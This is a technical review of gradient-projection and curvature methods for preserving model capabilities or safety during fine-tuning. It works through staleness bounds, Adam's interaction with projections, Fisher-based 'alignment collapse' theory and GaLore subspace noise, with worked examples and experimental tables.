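L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) ≤ Σεₜ + D Σ‖uₜ‖ + [β_L + (r − 1)β_Q] Σ‖uₜ‖² / 2

Here εₜ is the largest value of the cached term that the constraint allows at step t, D is the greatest length of the mismatch vector aₜ, and β_L and β_Q are the smoothness constants of the two losses. The interval r appears only in the last term. For a given total distance, a developer could shrink that term toward zero by taking ever smaller steps and refreshing at every step. The mismatch term would stay the same, because it depends on the total distance, not on how the developer divides it into steps.

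The bound holds only if the realized updates satisfy the cached constraint to within εₜ and the constants D, β_L and β_Q are valid at every point the run reaches. Even then it is only an upper limit, so the loss may rise much less or fall.

### A loss that doubles while every constraint holds

Ma and colleagues construct a case that reaches the bound, which shows that it cannot be improved without further assumptions. Their model has two weights, x and y, and its loss and reference loss are both (x² + y²)/2. The gradient at any point is then the point itself, and β is 1.

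Training starts at (1, 0), where the reference loss is 0.5, and caches the gradient h = (1, 0). Suppose the optimizer proposes the step (0.05, 0.1) ten times. Each time, the projection removes the first component, which would raise the reference loss, and leaves (0, 0.1). After ten steps the weights reach (1, 1), where the loss is 1. The loss has doubled even though every applied update was perpendicular to the cached gradient.

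The four terms add up to the increase of 0.5. The cached and mismatch terms are zero. After j steps the true gradient is (1, 0.1j), so the staleness term adds 0.01j at the next step, or 0.45 over the ten steps. The remainder adds 0.005 per step, or 0.05 in total. The bound is also 0.5, because the squared step lengths sum to 0.1 and 1 × 10 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.5.

A refresh at (1, 1) gives a new cached gradient, but in this construction training again moves at right angles to it. Each step is a tenth as long as the cached gradient, so the next ten steps are each (−0.1, 0.1). They take the weights to (0, 2), where the loss is 2, and the loss doubles in every block.

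In general, if each step is a times as long as the cached gradient, a block of r steps multiplies the loss by 1 + r²a². With a = 0.1, the refresh interval has these effects:

| Steps between refreshes | Increase after 10 steps | Loss after 100 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 21.7% | 7.1 times |
| 5 | 56.3% | 87 times |
| 10 | 100% | 1,024 times |

Refreshing at every step removes all the staleness, but the loss still rises by about 10.5 percent over ten steps because of the remainder. Smaller steps reduce this rise. With a = 0.01 and a refresh at every step, the loss rises by only 1 percent over a hundred steps. If the only refresh comes after those hundred steps, the loss doubles as before, because the weights travel the same distance between refreshes.

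A rising loss can also change a model's answer. In a second construction, Ma and colleagues start with a model that chooses the correct one of two answers by a margin of 0.5. They then take eight steps, each perpendicular to the cached gradient. The model switches to the wrong answer at the sixth step, and after the eighth the margin is −0.78.

These examples show what a constraint permits, and Ma and colleagues do not offer them as models of real training. The loss curves equally in every direction, and within each block every step points the same way. Steps that partly cancel do less damage. When the curvature is constant and every update is perpendicular to the cached gradient, staleness and the remainder together raise the reference loss over a block by exactly

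dᵀHd / 2

where d is the net change in the weights since the last refresh. Wandering back and forth costs little, while a steady push in one direction costs the most. Whether the curvature of a real model is large enough along alignment updates for this to matter is a separate question.

### How fast the reference gradient turns

The Hessian also determines how fast a protected gradient rotates. If g is the current reference gradient and H the Hessian of the reference loss, a small update u changes the gradient to approximately

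g + Hu

The part of Hu parallel to g changes the gradient's length. The part perpendicular to g turns it, by an angle of about

‖(Hu)⊥‖ / ‖g‖

in radians, as long as the angle is small. The direction therefore turns quickly when steps are long, when the loss curves sharply along them, or when the gradient is short. In the two-weight example the Hessian is the identity matrix, so Hu is simply u. The first step, (0, 0.1), turns the gradient by about 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, and ten steps turn it by 45 degrees.

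Dividing by ‖g‖ makes the direction unstable near a minimum of the reference loss, where the gradient shrinks to zero. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0.01, 0) instead of (1, 0). The same step of (0, 0.1) turns the gradient by 84 degrees, so the old direction is almost useless as a guide to the new one.

That larger rotation does no extra harm. From either starting point, the step adds (0, 0.1) to the gradient, and repeating it raises the loss by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 because the constraint is stale. The gradient near the minimum was so short that there was little first-order harm to prevent. A large angle between old and new reference gradients is therefore weak evidence of damage unless the researcher also reports the gradients' lengths.

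Reference gradients tend to be short because the model already has the abilities they protect. A language model's reference loss rarely gets close to zero, but its gradient can still be short if the gradients of individual examples mostly cancel. The average over a small sample may then point in a direction that depends heavily on which examples are in it. The method of Sun and colleagues hides this problem by rescaling reference gradients to length one, so a short, unreliable gradient blocks its direction as fully as a long, reliable one.

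### Why the smoothness constant is hard to know

For the bound to hold, β must be at least as large as the strongest curvature anywhere along the run, measured by the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue. A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute or store.

Standard algorithms repeatedly multiply the matrix by vectors instead of building it in full, but even this is difficult for large models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, explain that the fast attention code in modern training software typically lacks the second derivatives these products need. The algorithms can also take hundreds of iterations and may fail to converge. Most studies therefore use models with only about 10 million parameters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) instead estimates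 curvature from how a model responds to perturbations. In Pythia-14m, which is small enough to compute the true largest eigenvalue, the estimate closely followed that value through pretraining.

Measuring curvature once would not be enough, because it changes during training. At a constant learning rate, the largest eigenvalue tends to rise to a level set by the learning rate and then hover around it. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, that level is 2/η. Kalra and colleagues found signs of this rise in checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

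The paper used a measure that takes less compute, critical sharpness, which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which a step along the current update direction would raise the loss. Estimating it takes only five or six forward passes. However, it measures curvature only along that direction, and the bound needs the largest curvature in any direction. The paper also introduces a relative version that measures the curvature of one loss during training on another, which is closer to tracking a reference loss during alignment.

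Neither version suits projected updates well. The quadratic approximation behind critical sharpness divides the curvature along the update by the inner product of the update and the gradient. Projection makes that inner product zero or nearly zero, so the ratio becomes extremely large or undefined even when the curvature is modest.

The constant also depends on how the developer writes down the weights. LoRA represents a weight change as a product BA of two small matrices. Ma and colleagues point out that multiplying B by a number and dividing A by the same number changes the lengths of the two factors but not the model. If the number is 10, the curvature with respect to A rises a hundredfold.

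For these reasons, the refresh-length bound is more useful for showing how harm scales than for choosing a refresh interval. Ma and colleagues treat the smoothness constants as assumptions. A developer can measure the effect of a particular step without these constants by evaluating the reference loss before and after it, as they did in their experiments. Subtracting the inner product of the fresh gradient and the realized update from the change in loss gives an estimate of the remainder, including any numerical error. This measures harm that has already happened, while a usable value of β would bound it in advance.

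### How Adam undoes a projection

The bound assumes that the realized update satisfies the cached constraint. With Adam, projecting the gradient does not ensure this. Adam keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares, one entry per weight, and changes each weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero. At the first step, the corrected m is the gradient and the corrected √v is its absolute value, so their ratio is just the sign of each entry.

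Suppose the reference gradient is (3, 4) and the alignment gradient is (1, −7). Their inner product is −25, so a plain descent step would raise the reference loss. Projection turns the alignment gradient into (4, −3), which is perpendicular to (3, 4). Adam then keeps only the signs, (1, −1), and moves the weights by (−η, η). The reference loss therefore rises by −3η + 4η = η.

Without projection, Adam would have started from (1, −7), which has the same signs, and taken the same step, so the projection had no effect here.

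Later steps depend on the history in m and v, but the problem remains. If Adam multiplies entry i of a projected gradient p by a scale dᵢ, the inner product with the reference gradient h becomes

Σ dᵢhᵢpᵢ

Projection ensures only that Σ hᵢpᵢ is zero before scaling. Scaling the pᵢ keeps the sum at zero if all the scales are equal, as they are in plain gradient descent or when a developer shortens the whole gradient to a maximum length. Adam's scales are generally unequal, so the scaled sum can be nonzero. This error appears in the cached-constraint term, but refreshing the cached gradient cannot remove it because a newly computed gradient has the same problem.

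Early projection methods avoided this problem because they used plain gradient descent. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that agents learning three games in sequence forgot earlier ones when projected gradients passed through Adam. It therefore projects Adam's output instead. In the two-weight example, that would change the step from (−η, η) to (−1.12η, 0.84η), which is perpendicular to (3, 4) and still reduces the alignment loss.

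In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on eight examples for 60 Adam steps while protecting the leading 99 percent of singular directions on both the input and output sides of each matrix. They measured the leak directly, as the rise in loss on unrelated sentences.

| Where they projected | Share of weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
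|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| Gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| Update, after Adam | 0% | 0.13 |
| Both | 0% | 3.28 |

The 69 percent figure partly reflects how much they protected. In a square matrix, their constraint leaves only about 0.01 percent of the dimensions free, so almost any disturbance lands in a protected direction. A method that protects two directions out of billions may leak much less. In the last row, projecting twice removed the leak but did more harm than projecting only the gradient, so leakage alone does not determine the damage.

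A second effect arises when a method only partly removes the gradient along a protected direction. Suppose the direction lies along a single weight, the gradient there is constant, and the method halves it. Adam's m and √v both halve, so their ratio and the step stay the same. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) predict in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* that removing a share α of the gradient inflates Adam's effective learning rate along that direction by a factor of 1/(1 − α). For α = 0.5 they predict a factor of 2, and they measured 2.14 in a 256-million-parameter model. The formula is exact only for directions that lie along a single weight.

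Hu and colleagues' repair uses the modified gradient for m and the original gradient for v. Across eight text domains, this reduced the forgetting score to 9.1, from 11.0 when both averages used the modified gradient and 12.6 with no protection. When the domains overlapped heavily, the repair scored 14.1, worse than the unprotected model's 13.2. Hu and colleagues lowered this to 9.4 by making the protection weaken automatically as overlap increased. The repair also does not restore orthogonality, because dividing by √v still scales weights by different amounts.

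Projecting after Adam satisfies the cached constraint, but the projected step is not generally the steepest allowed descent and may even raise the alignment loss. It also does not guarantee better retention. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, projecting before Adam preserved far more old answers than projecting after it.

Momentum also causes a problem at each refresh, because the average m still contains gradients projected with the old directions. It can therefore point partly along the new ones even if the latest gradient doesn't. Helcig and Alistarh (2026), in *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds*, face the same issue when choosing how strongly to compress each part of a model within a fixed total size. The direction of their constraint changes slightly at every step, so they project m again each time. They also correct the weights after every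 Adam step to remove what Adam's uneven scaling added.

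## Whether curvature defeats a fixed constraint

Ma and colleagues show that a fixed constraint can fail. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that curvature "inevitably" bends training back into the directions a developer wants to avoid, unless the developer keeps updating the projection.

They study the reverse of the alignment tax, asking why fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data, such as math problems, makes it more willing to answer harmful requests. But the mathematics is the same for any protected skill, so it would also apply to general ability lost during safety training.

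### Sensitive directions

When a model performs a skill as well as it can, the gradient of the skill's loss is zero. There is then no first-order harm to prevent, and only curvature matters. Springer and colleagues measure the curvature with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a small change in the weights alters the model's predictions. If s is the gradient of the log-probability of a response, the matrix is the average of ssᵀ over prompts for the skill and responses sampled from the model:

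F = E[ssᵀ]

A small weight change Δ then raises the skill's loss by approximately

ΔᵀFΔ / 2

The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are the sensitive directions. If one direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and another has 0.01, moving the weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along the first and by 0.00005 along the second.

This formula assumes that the starting model gives exactly the ideal distribution of responses. An appendix relaxes the assumption, but even the relaxed version can hold only if the gradient of the skill's loss is zero. For a real model with a nonzero reference gradient, the first-order term r·Δ must be added to the formula.

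Springer and colleagues reject the idea that an unrelated update is unlikely to affect a skill just because the skill depends on only a few directions. They argue that training updates are not random and that their direction changes as the weights change. If an update were random, with 10 sensitive directions and 3 billion weights, on average one part in 300 million of its squared length would lie in the sensitive subspace.

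### The fourth-power law

Let g be the gradient of the new fine-tuning loss at the start, C the Hessian of that loss, and P the projection onto the span of the k leading eigenvectors of F. The argument needs three conditions:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity:** the k leading eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality:** the starting gradient almost misses the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
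3. **Curvature coupling:** ‖F^½PCg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ, where F^½ is the matrix square root of F.

The vector Cg describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with ever smaller steps, the weights after time t have moved by

−tg + t²Cg/2 + O(t³)

The first term lies almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace, but the second has a component inside it. Weighted by F^½, the displacement inside the subspace is at least γt²/2, minus an error proportional to εt and another of order t³. Half the square of γt²/2 is γ²t⁴/8, so the predicted loss grows with the fourth power of training time. Doubling the time multiplies the predicted loss by 16, and Springer and colleagues offer this rapid growth as an explanation for safety failures that look sudden.

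A model with two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism. Let the skill's loss be y²/2 and the new loss −x + xy. At the origin the new loss has gradient (−1, 0), so training starts by moving along x, which doesn't affect the skill. But the gradient's second component is x, so as x grows, training also changes y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2, so the skill's loss is about t⁴/8.

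The general proof has a gap because the quadratic formula for the loss leaves out terms of order ‖Δ‖³. Since ‖Δ‖ grows in proportion to t, the final bound is γ²t⁴/8 minus a term of order t³. For small t, the subtracted term can be larger, which makes the bound useless in the early phase it is meant to describe. The proof would have to show that the cubic terms vanish, as they do in the example, or that they are small enough.

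Weak directions may also obscure the fourth-power growth in loss. The first condition allows curvature of up to ε outside the sensitive subspace, and the weights move along those directions at full speed. The resulting loss can reach εt²‖g‖²/2, which exceeds any fixed multiple of t⁴ when t is small enough. The total loss would then be larger and would grow quadratically at first.

### Projecting every update

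The theorem describes gradient flow without projection. Its second condition says that the starting gradient is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive subspace, which is much weaker than removing the sensitive part of every update. If every realized update uₜ satisfies Puₜ = 0, then

P(θ_T − θ₀) = Σ Puₜ = 0

The total displacement never enters the fixed subspace, however sharply the new loss curves. In the two-weight example, curvature keeps pushing the model along y, but projection deletes the y component of each update, so the skill's loss stays at zero.

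Together, the low-rank condition and the quadratic formula limit the harm under a fixed projection to ε‖Δ‖²/2, plus third-order terms. The theorem therefore does not support the conclusion that null-space projections protect only the starting point. Springer and colleagues cite Niu and colleagues' method as one of these defenses, but it projects the gradient at every step. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar design, which computes a projection matrix once from the aligned model and multiplies every fine-tuning update by it. Either method can still allow some movement in the protected directions because of its tolerance or its optimizer, but that is a different problem from the bending of an unprojected path.

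### When the sensitive directions turn

A fixed constraint can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate. Suppose the skill's loss is

(y + 0.1x²)² / 2

The loss depends only on the quantity y + 0.1x², whose gradient is (0.2x, 1). At the origin the sensitive direction is the y axis. A constraint computed there holds y at zero while training moves the model along x. By x = 1 the sensitive direction has turned by 11 degrees and the loss is 0.005. By x = 2 it has turned by 22 degrees and the loss has grown 16-fold to 0.08.

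The loss grows as a fourth power even though the constraint is perfectly enforced, and this growth comes entirely from the direction's rotation. Re-estimating the direction at every small step would keep the model close to the curve y = −0.1x², where the loss is zero. This is a good reason to track the subspace, as Springer and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't follow from their main theorem.

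However, they write in the main text that rotation adds "only constant-factor and lower-order corrections". If that were true of a projected run, a fixed projection would do almost as well as an updated one.

The appendix gives rotation more weight. It uses the Davis-Kahan theorem, which limits the rotation to a multiple of the change in the matrix, as Zhu and colleagues' bound does for weight matrices. The Fisher matrix changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, so the rotation angle does too. Multiplying that angle by the distance gives a correction of ρt², where ρ is a constant, which is the same order as the drift of γt²/2. The appendix states that the fourth-power law holds if γ > ρ, but γt²/2 − ρt² is positive only if γ > 2ρ.

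The correction also applies only to an unprojected run, where it bounds how much rotation could reduce the measured drift. It does not establish how much harm rotation does when every update obeys an old projection, or how much refreshing the projection would help, which is what a developer needs to know.

### What each fixed constraint leaves uncontrolled

A Taylor expansion of the reference loss L separates the cases. Let Δ be the total displacement since the developer computed the constraint, r the reference gradient at that point and H the Hessian there:

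L(θ₀ + Δ) − L(θ₀) = r·Δ + ΔᵀHΔ/2 + third-order terms

A fixed gradient constraint makes r·Δ zero. The remaining loss can be as large as λ₁‖Δ‖²/2 plus third-order terms, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of H. Ma and colleagues divide this second-order loss into staleness and a finite-step remainder.

A developer can also forbid movement along the k eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues. The limit then becomes

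λₖ₊₁‖Δ‖²/2 + M‖Δ‖³/6

where M limits how fast the Hessian changes with distance. The first term is the tail, the loss from weaker directions left unprotected. The cubic term includes the effect of rotation, because the leading eigenvectors can turn only if the Hessian changes.

For illustration, let λ₁ = 10, λₖ₊₁ = 0.1 and M = 6:

| Distance moved | Most loss with gradient constraint | Most loss with curvature constraint added | Ratio |
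|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000501 | 0.000006 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.0015 | 34 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.05 | 5.7 |

Covering curvature helps most when the model stays close to its starting point. Below a distance of 0.05, most of what remains is the tail, which the developer can reduce by protecting more directions. Beyond that distance the cubic term dominates, so the developer has to refresh the constraint or limit how far the model moves.

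*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) tested a fixed curvature constraint on model editing, which changes particular facts a model has learned. It estimated curvature from Wikipedia text for five layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. It approximated each layer's full curvature matrix by combining two small matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from gradients at its outputs. It then removed the high-curvature components from every editing gradient.

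They used the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the part of the Hessian that comes from changes in the model's predictions. If a direction has exactly zero curvature in this matrix, moving along it leaves the predictions unchanged to first order, so the direction is also perpendicular to the reference gradient. If near-zero curvature is counted as zero, this is only approximately true, and a large reference gradient may need to be protected separately.

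After 3,000 edits from one dataset, general ability was almost intact:

| Test | Before editing | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed curvature constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.5 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| IFEval | 69.3 | 45.0 | 67.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.7 | 48.7 | 50.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.0 | 43.0 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 50.0 | 76.0 |

The constraint didn't prevent learning. With question-and-answer prompts, the edited model gave the new answer 80.5 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. A variant processed the edits in batches and added each batch's curvature to a running average, but never recomputed the curvature of the Wikipedia text. It kept IFEval at 70.2 and GSM8K at 74.0. These results are strong evidence that a fixed projection doesn't have to fail, but the main run took only about four minutes, so it is weak evidence about thousands of post-training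 steps.

Ikram and colleagues also prove that, for a single layer, an exact curvature constraint allows every change that an exact activation constraint allows, but not necessarily the reverse. The stricter activation constraint did not preserve more capability in practice. Adam-NSCL, which approximates it, left IFEval at 29.6 and GSM8K at 39.5 after the same edits, so its approximate null space evidently allowed harmful changes.

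In a smaller test, Ikram and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network to classify clothing. This time they recomputed the projection whenever the weights had changed by more than 25 percent, because they expected drift to make it inaccurate. The refresh interval therefore depends on how far the weights have moved, as does the cubic term.

### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets. An AI judge then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

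| Fine-tuning data | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Random instructions | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| School math | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Instructions selected to damage safety | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
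| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

They compared these ratings with an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, which is twice the loss the quadratic formula predicts. To make the score computable, they compressed each module's weight change to 4,096 numbers by random projection and estimated F from 100 safe answers. The eigenvalues of F fell off steeply in every module, as the first condition requires.

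With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was higher for bad advice and openly harmful data than for the benign datasets. It did not clearly separate the selected instructions from benign data, even though those instructions raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. School math is also evidence against the score, because it raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42 even though the benign datasets had low overlap.

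With LoRA, the overlap score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new leading directions, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model less reliable. Two of the LoRA runs on Llama scored 1.10 for harmfulness, compared with 1.11 before training, although Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

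The score uses the final weights, so it tests whether the Fisher matrix can rank the damage from completed runs, not how the displacement grew. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices track the loss of safety over training, so the fourth-power curve remains unmeasured. Springer and colleagues did not estimate γ, because the required second derivatives take too much computation. They also did not compare fixed and updated projections.

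### Later evidence

Four of the original authors have since softened the claim. In an abstract listed under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) present the three conditions as sufficient for cases in which "static first-order protection can fail". They still derive fourth-power growth along gradient flow but no longer call failure inevitable.

The quadratic formula has better support than the fourth-power law. *The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, reports that the formula explained 99.1 percent of the variation in lost alignment across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B. The paper also derives a law for sequential adaptation in which the loss grows quadratically with the number of steps. This law and the fourth-power law can both be right under different assumptions. If updates overlap the sensitive directions from the start, displacement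 grows in proportion to time and the loss grows with the square of time.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, came closer to testing the path itself by tracking the accumulated weight change in Qwen3-8B at each step. The projection of that change on directions associated with danger rose steadily, while its projection on a safety direction stayed near zero. This is evidence of systematic drift, but a steady rise in displacement does not establish a fourth-power rise in loss.

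Curvature also matters when further training reverses fine-tuning. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports an experiment in which Pythia-70M, a very small language model, was trained again on pretraining text after fine-tuning. The second-order part of each step's change in the fine-tuning loss mattered more when the earlier training had used a higher proportion of fine-tuning data.

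*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the instability argument. Safety collapsed to a similar degree whether fine-tuning examples were chosen for strong gradient conflict, for weak conflict or at random. The safety Fisher matrix was also more concentrated than that of a science question task. Its largest eigenvalue made up 49.1 percent of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27.1 percent for science.

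After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest safety eigenvalue in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold, while the science eigenvalue rose 1.2-fold. A protected direction could have become sharper, in which case an old projection would still cover it, or a new direction could have become sharp and escaped the projection. The rise alone therefore does not show that the direction rotated. It may also be partly due to lost safety, because Guo and colleagues built their matrix from gradients on fixed refusal answers, and those gradients tend to grow as a model becomes less likely to refuse.

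*SafeAnchor* (2026) measured rotation directly as Llama-2-7B-Chat adapted to a series of domains. The mean cosine between the model's safety subspaces was at least 0.87 for neighboring stages and 0.82 between the first and last, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces. However, a direction with a cosine of 0.82 to the old subspace has 57 percent of its length outside it, so a constraint fixed to that subspace could still allow harm. The method also updates its previous basis incrementally at each stage, which may make the subspace look more stable than a fresh estimate would.

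## Separating real rotation from sampling noise

*SafeAnchor* reports a mean cosine of 0.82 between a model's first and last safety subspaces. The subspace may have rotated during training, but sampling error could also have lowered the cosine, because each subspace was estimated from limited data.

Suppose the true gradient is a vector of length 1 and never changes. A developer estimates it from a batch of examples and gets the true gradient plus an error, also of length 1. In a space with millions of dimensions, that error is usually almost perpendicular both to the true gradient and to the error from any other batch. Two such estimates have an inner product of about 1 and lengths of about √2, so their cosine is about 1/2 and they are about 60 degrees apart. If the developer made one estimate at step 0 and the other at step 200, they could mistake this sampling noise for a real rotation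 of the gradient.

A researcher can measure sampling error by estimating a direction twice at the same training step, using different data each time. The difference between the two estimates is the noise floor. Thomas ran this control on the subspaces that GaLore computes.

### The same-step control

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, set out to reduce the memory that training needs. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, Adam's two running averages take up 2mn extra numbers. When m is no larger than n, GaLore reduces this as follows:

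1. Every T steps, decompose the current gradient matrix G and store its r leading left singular vectors as the columns of a matrix P.
2. At each step, compress the gradient to PᵀG, which has only r rows.
3. Run Adam on the compressed gradient and multiply the result by P to get an update for the full matrix.

GaLore stores mr + 2nr extra numbers. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with r = 1,024, that is 12.6 million instead of 33.6 million. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 150,000 steps with 8-bit Adam, which stores its running averages at lower precision, had a perplexity of 14.65 with GaLore and 14.61 without it. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.) Zhao and colleagues call the gradient's low-rank structure "slow-changing", but they expect its leading subspace to shift, so they recompute P. In their tests, any refresh interval from 50 to 1,000 steps worked about equally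 well.

Thomas measured the chordal distance between successive subspaces in Pythia-1B, with a refresh every 50 steps. At ranks from 32 to 256, the distance was 96.7 to 99.6 percent of its maximum, so the subspace seemed to be replaced almost completely at each refresh.

For the control, Thomas kept the weights of a pretrained Pythia-160M fixed and computed the gradients of four weight matrices on 128 batches, each containing eight 512-token passages. The top-128 subspaces from different batches disagreed on average by 0.725 of the maximum. Over a full refresh interval of training at the same model size, the disagreement was 0.742, so nearly all of the apparent rotation was present even when the weights didn't change.

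The noise floor rose during pretraining, from 0.648 to 0.710 across five checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000. Thomas says the rotation across time exceeds the floor by "at most a few percent" at every stage, but at step 1,000 the gap is 0.094. Some of the early rotation may therefore be real.

### How much of the disagreement is chance

Even random subspaces fall short of the maximum distance because they overlap a little by chance, and they overlap more when they fill a larger share of the space. In Pythia-160M, where each subspace takes up 128 of 768 dimensions, two random subspaces would typically be 0.80 of the maximum distance apart. The measured values of 0.725 and 0.742 are therefore close to what unrelated subspaces would give.

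The Pythia-1B figures are harder to explain. At that model's width of 2,048, random subspaces of rank 128 would score about 0.89, yet Thomas reports 0.967. If that figure is correct, successive subspaces overlapped less than unrelated ones would. The code may have compared the two bases column by column, which would give about 0.99 for random subspaces. Thomas describes such a comparison in the appendix but states that the reported figures use principal angles. The 160M control doesn't have this problem and is the better evidence.

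Chance also affects the reproducible rank, the number of directions that reappear when the estimate is repeated on fresh data. Thomas estimates it as

k* = Σ cos² θᵢ

where the sum runs over the principal angles between two same-step subspaces. At Pythia-160M, k* averaged about 39 of 128, ranging from 31 for the attention output matrix to 48 for the matrix that produces attention queries, keys and values. But two random subspaces of this size would have a k* of 128²/768, or about 21.

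A simple model can allow for this by assuming that s directions reappear exactly and the rest are random. The expected k* in a space of width d is then s + (128 − s)²/(d − s). The last column of the table gives the value of s that solves this equation. The measured columns come from Thomas's survey of eleven pretrained models, which used smaller batches.

| Model | Width | Same-step distance | Random subspaces | k* | k* corrected for chance |
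|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 50 | 30 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 38 | 23 |
| GPT-2-large | 1,280 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 43 | 36 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 25 | 19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 21 | 18 |
| ViT-B (images) | 768 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 76 | 71 |

The survey also covered Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B, which scored 0.78 and 0.81. All ten language models had a high noise floor, so the effect isn't specific to Pythia. GaLore didn't cause it either, because every model was trained with ordinary Adam.

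Thomas concludes that the problem gets worse with scale because k* falls from 50 to 21 across the Pythia models. More than half of that fall is due to chance, since 128 directions span a quarter of the smallest model's width but only a thirty-second of the largest one's. Corrected for chance, k* drops only from 23 to 18 between 160M and 6.9B, but at least three quarters of the 128 directions fail to reappear in every Pythia model.

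### Why most directions fail to reappear

The Davis-Kahan theorem explains why so many directions are unstable. Let A be a symmetric matrix and E an error added to it. Let δ be the gap between the r-th eigenvalue of A and the next eigenvalue of A + E. If θ is the largest principal angle between the top-r subspaces of A and A + E, then

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ

where ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E. For GaLore's subspace, A is GGᵀ. A subspace is well determined only if the gap is large compared with the error.

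For example, suppose a 2-by-2 diagonal matrix has entries 1 + δ and 1, and the error adds either 0.01 or −0.01 to both off-diagonal entries. If δ is 1, the leading eigenvectors of the two estimates are about 1 degree apart. If δ is 0.01, they are 63 degrees apart. If δ is zero, they are perpendicular, because the original matrix has no preferred direction and the error alone determines the leading eigenvector.

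The singular values of gradient matrices have no useful gap at rank 128. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, Thomas found that at most about 20 directions held half of the gradient's squared length. After those, the singular values declined smoothly, with no neighboring pair differing by more than 3 percent. The 128th was only about 0.5 percent larger than the 129th. A cutoff at 128 therefore separates directions of almost equal strength, and a small error can change which ones are included.

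The theorem gives only an upper limit on the disagreement, so a large disagreement is possible when there is no gap, but the theorem doesn't prove that one occurs. The evidence for that comes from the same-step control.

### Why averaging helps so slowly

If the smooth tail of the spectrum were pure noise, averaging N gradients would shrink its singular values in proportion to N^(−1/2), so averaging 64 gradients should make them eight times smaller. The real directions would keep their strength, so a gap would eventually open between them and the noise.

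In Thomas's four matrices, it became only 2.5 to 4 times smaller, close to the factor of 2.8 that N^(−1/4) scaling predicts. Thomas concludes that most of the tail is real gradient, which averaging reveals more clearly but does not remove. The strength of these real directions also declines smoothly, so averaging doesn't open a gap at rank 128. Nearby passages from the same document could have given the batches similar errors, which would also slow the shrinkage, but shuffling the documents left most of the effect in place.

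Averaging 64 batches removed only 24 to 29 percent of the same-step disagreement in models from 160M to 2.8B parameters. The experiments stopped there, at about 260,000 tokens, so they don't establish Thomas's claim that no amount of averaging would make the subspace well defined. The gradient on an entire dataset has definite top-128 directions unless two singular values tie exactly. Finding those directions might still take an impractical amount of data, because neighboring singular values are only half a percent apart.

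Thomas also computed GaLore's basis from a running average of GGᵀ at Pythia-1B, with windows as long as 10,000 steps. Final perplexity stayed between 21.03 and 21.39 for every window length, so a smoother basis brought no benefit. The basis reportedly still moved by 84 percent of the maximum at each refresh, though this figure comes from the same series as the puzzling 1B measurements.

### Why GaLore works anyway

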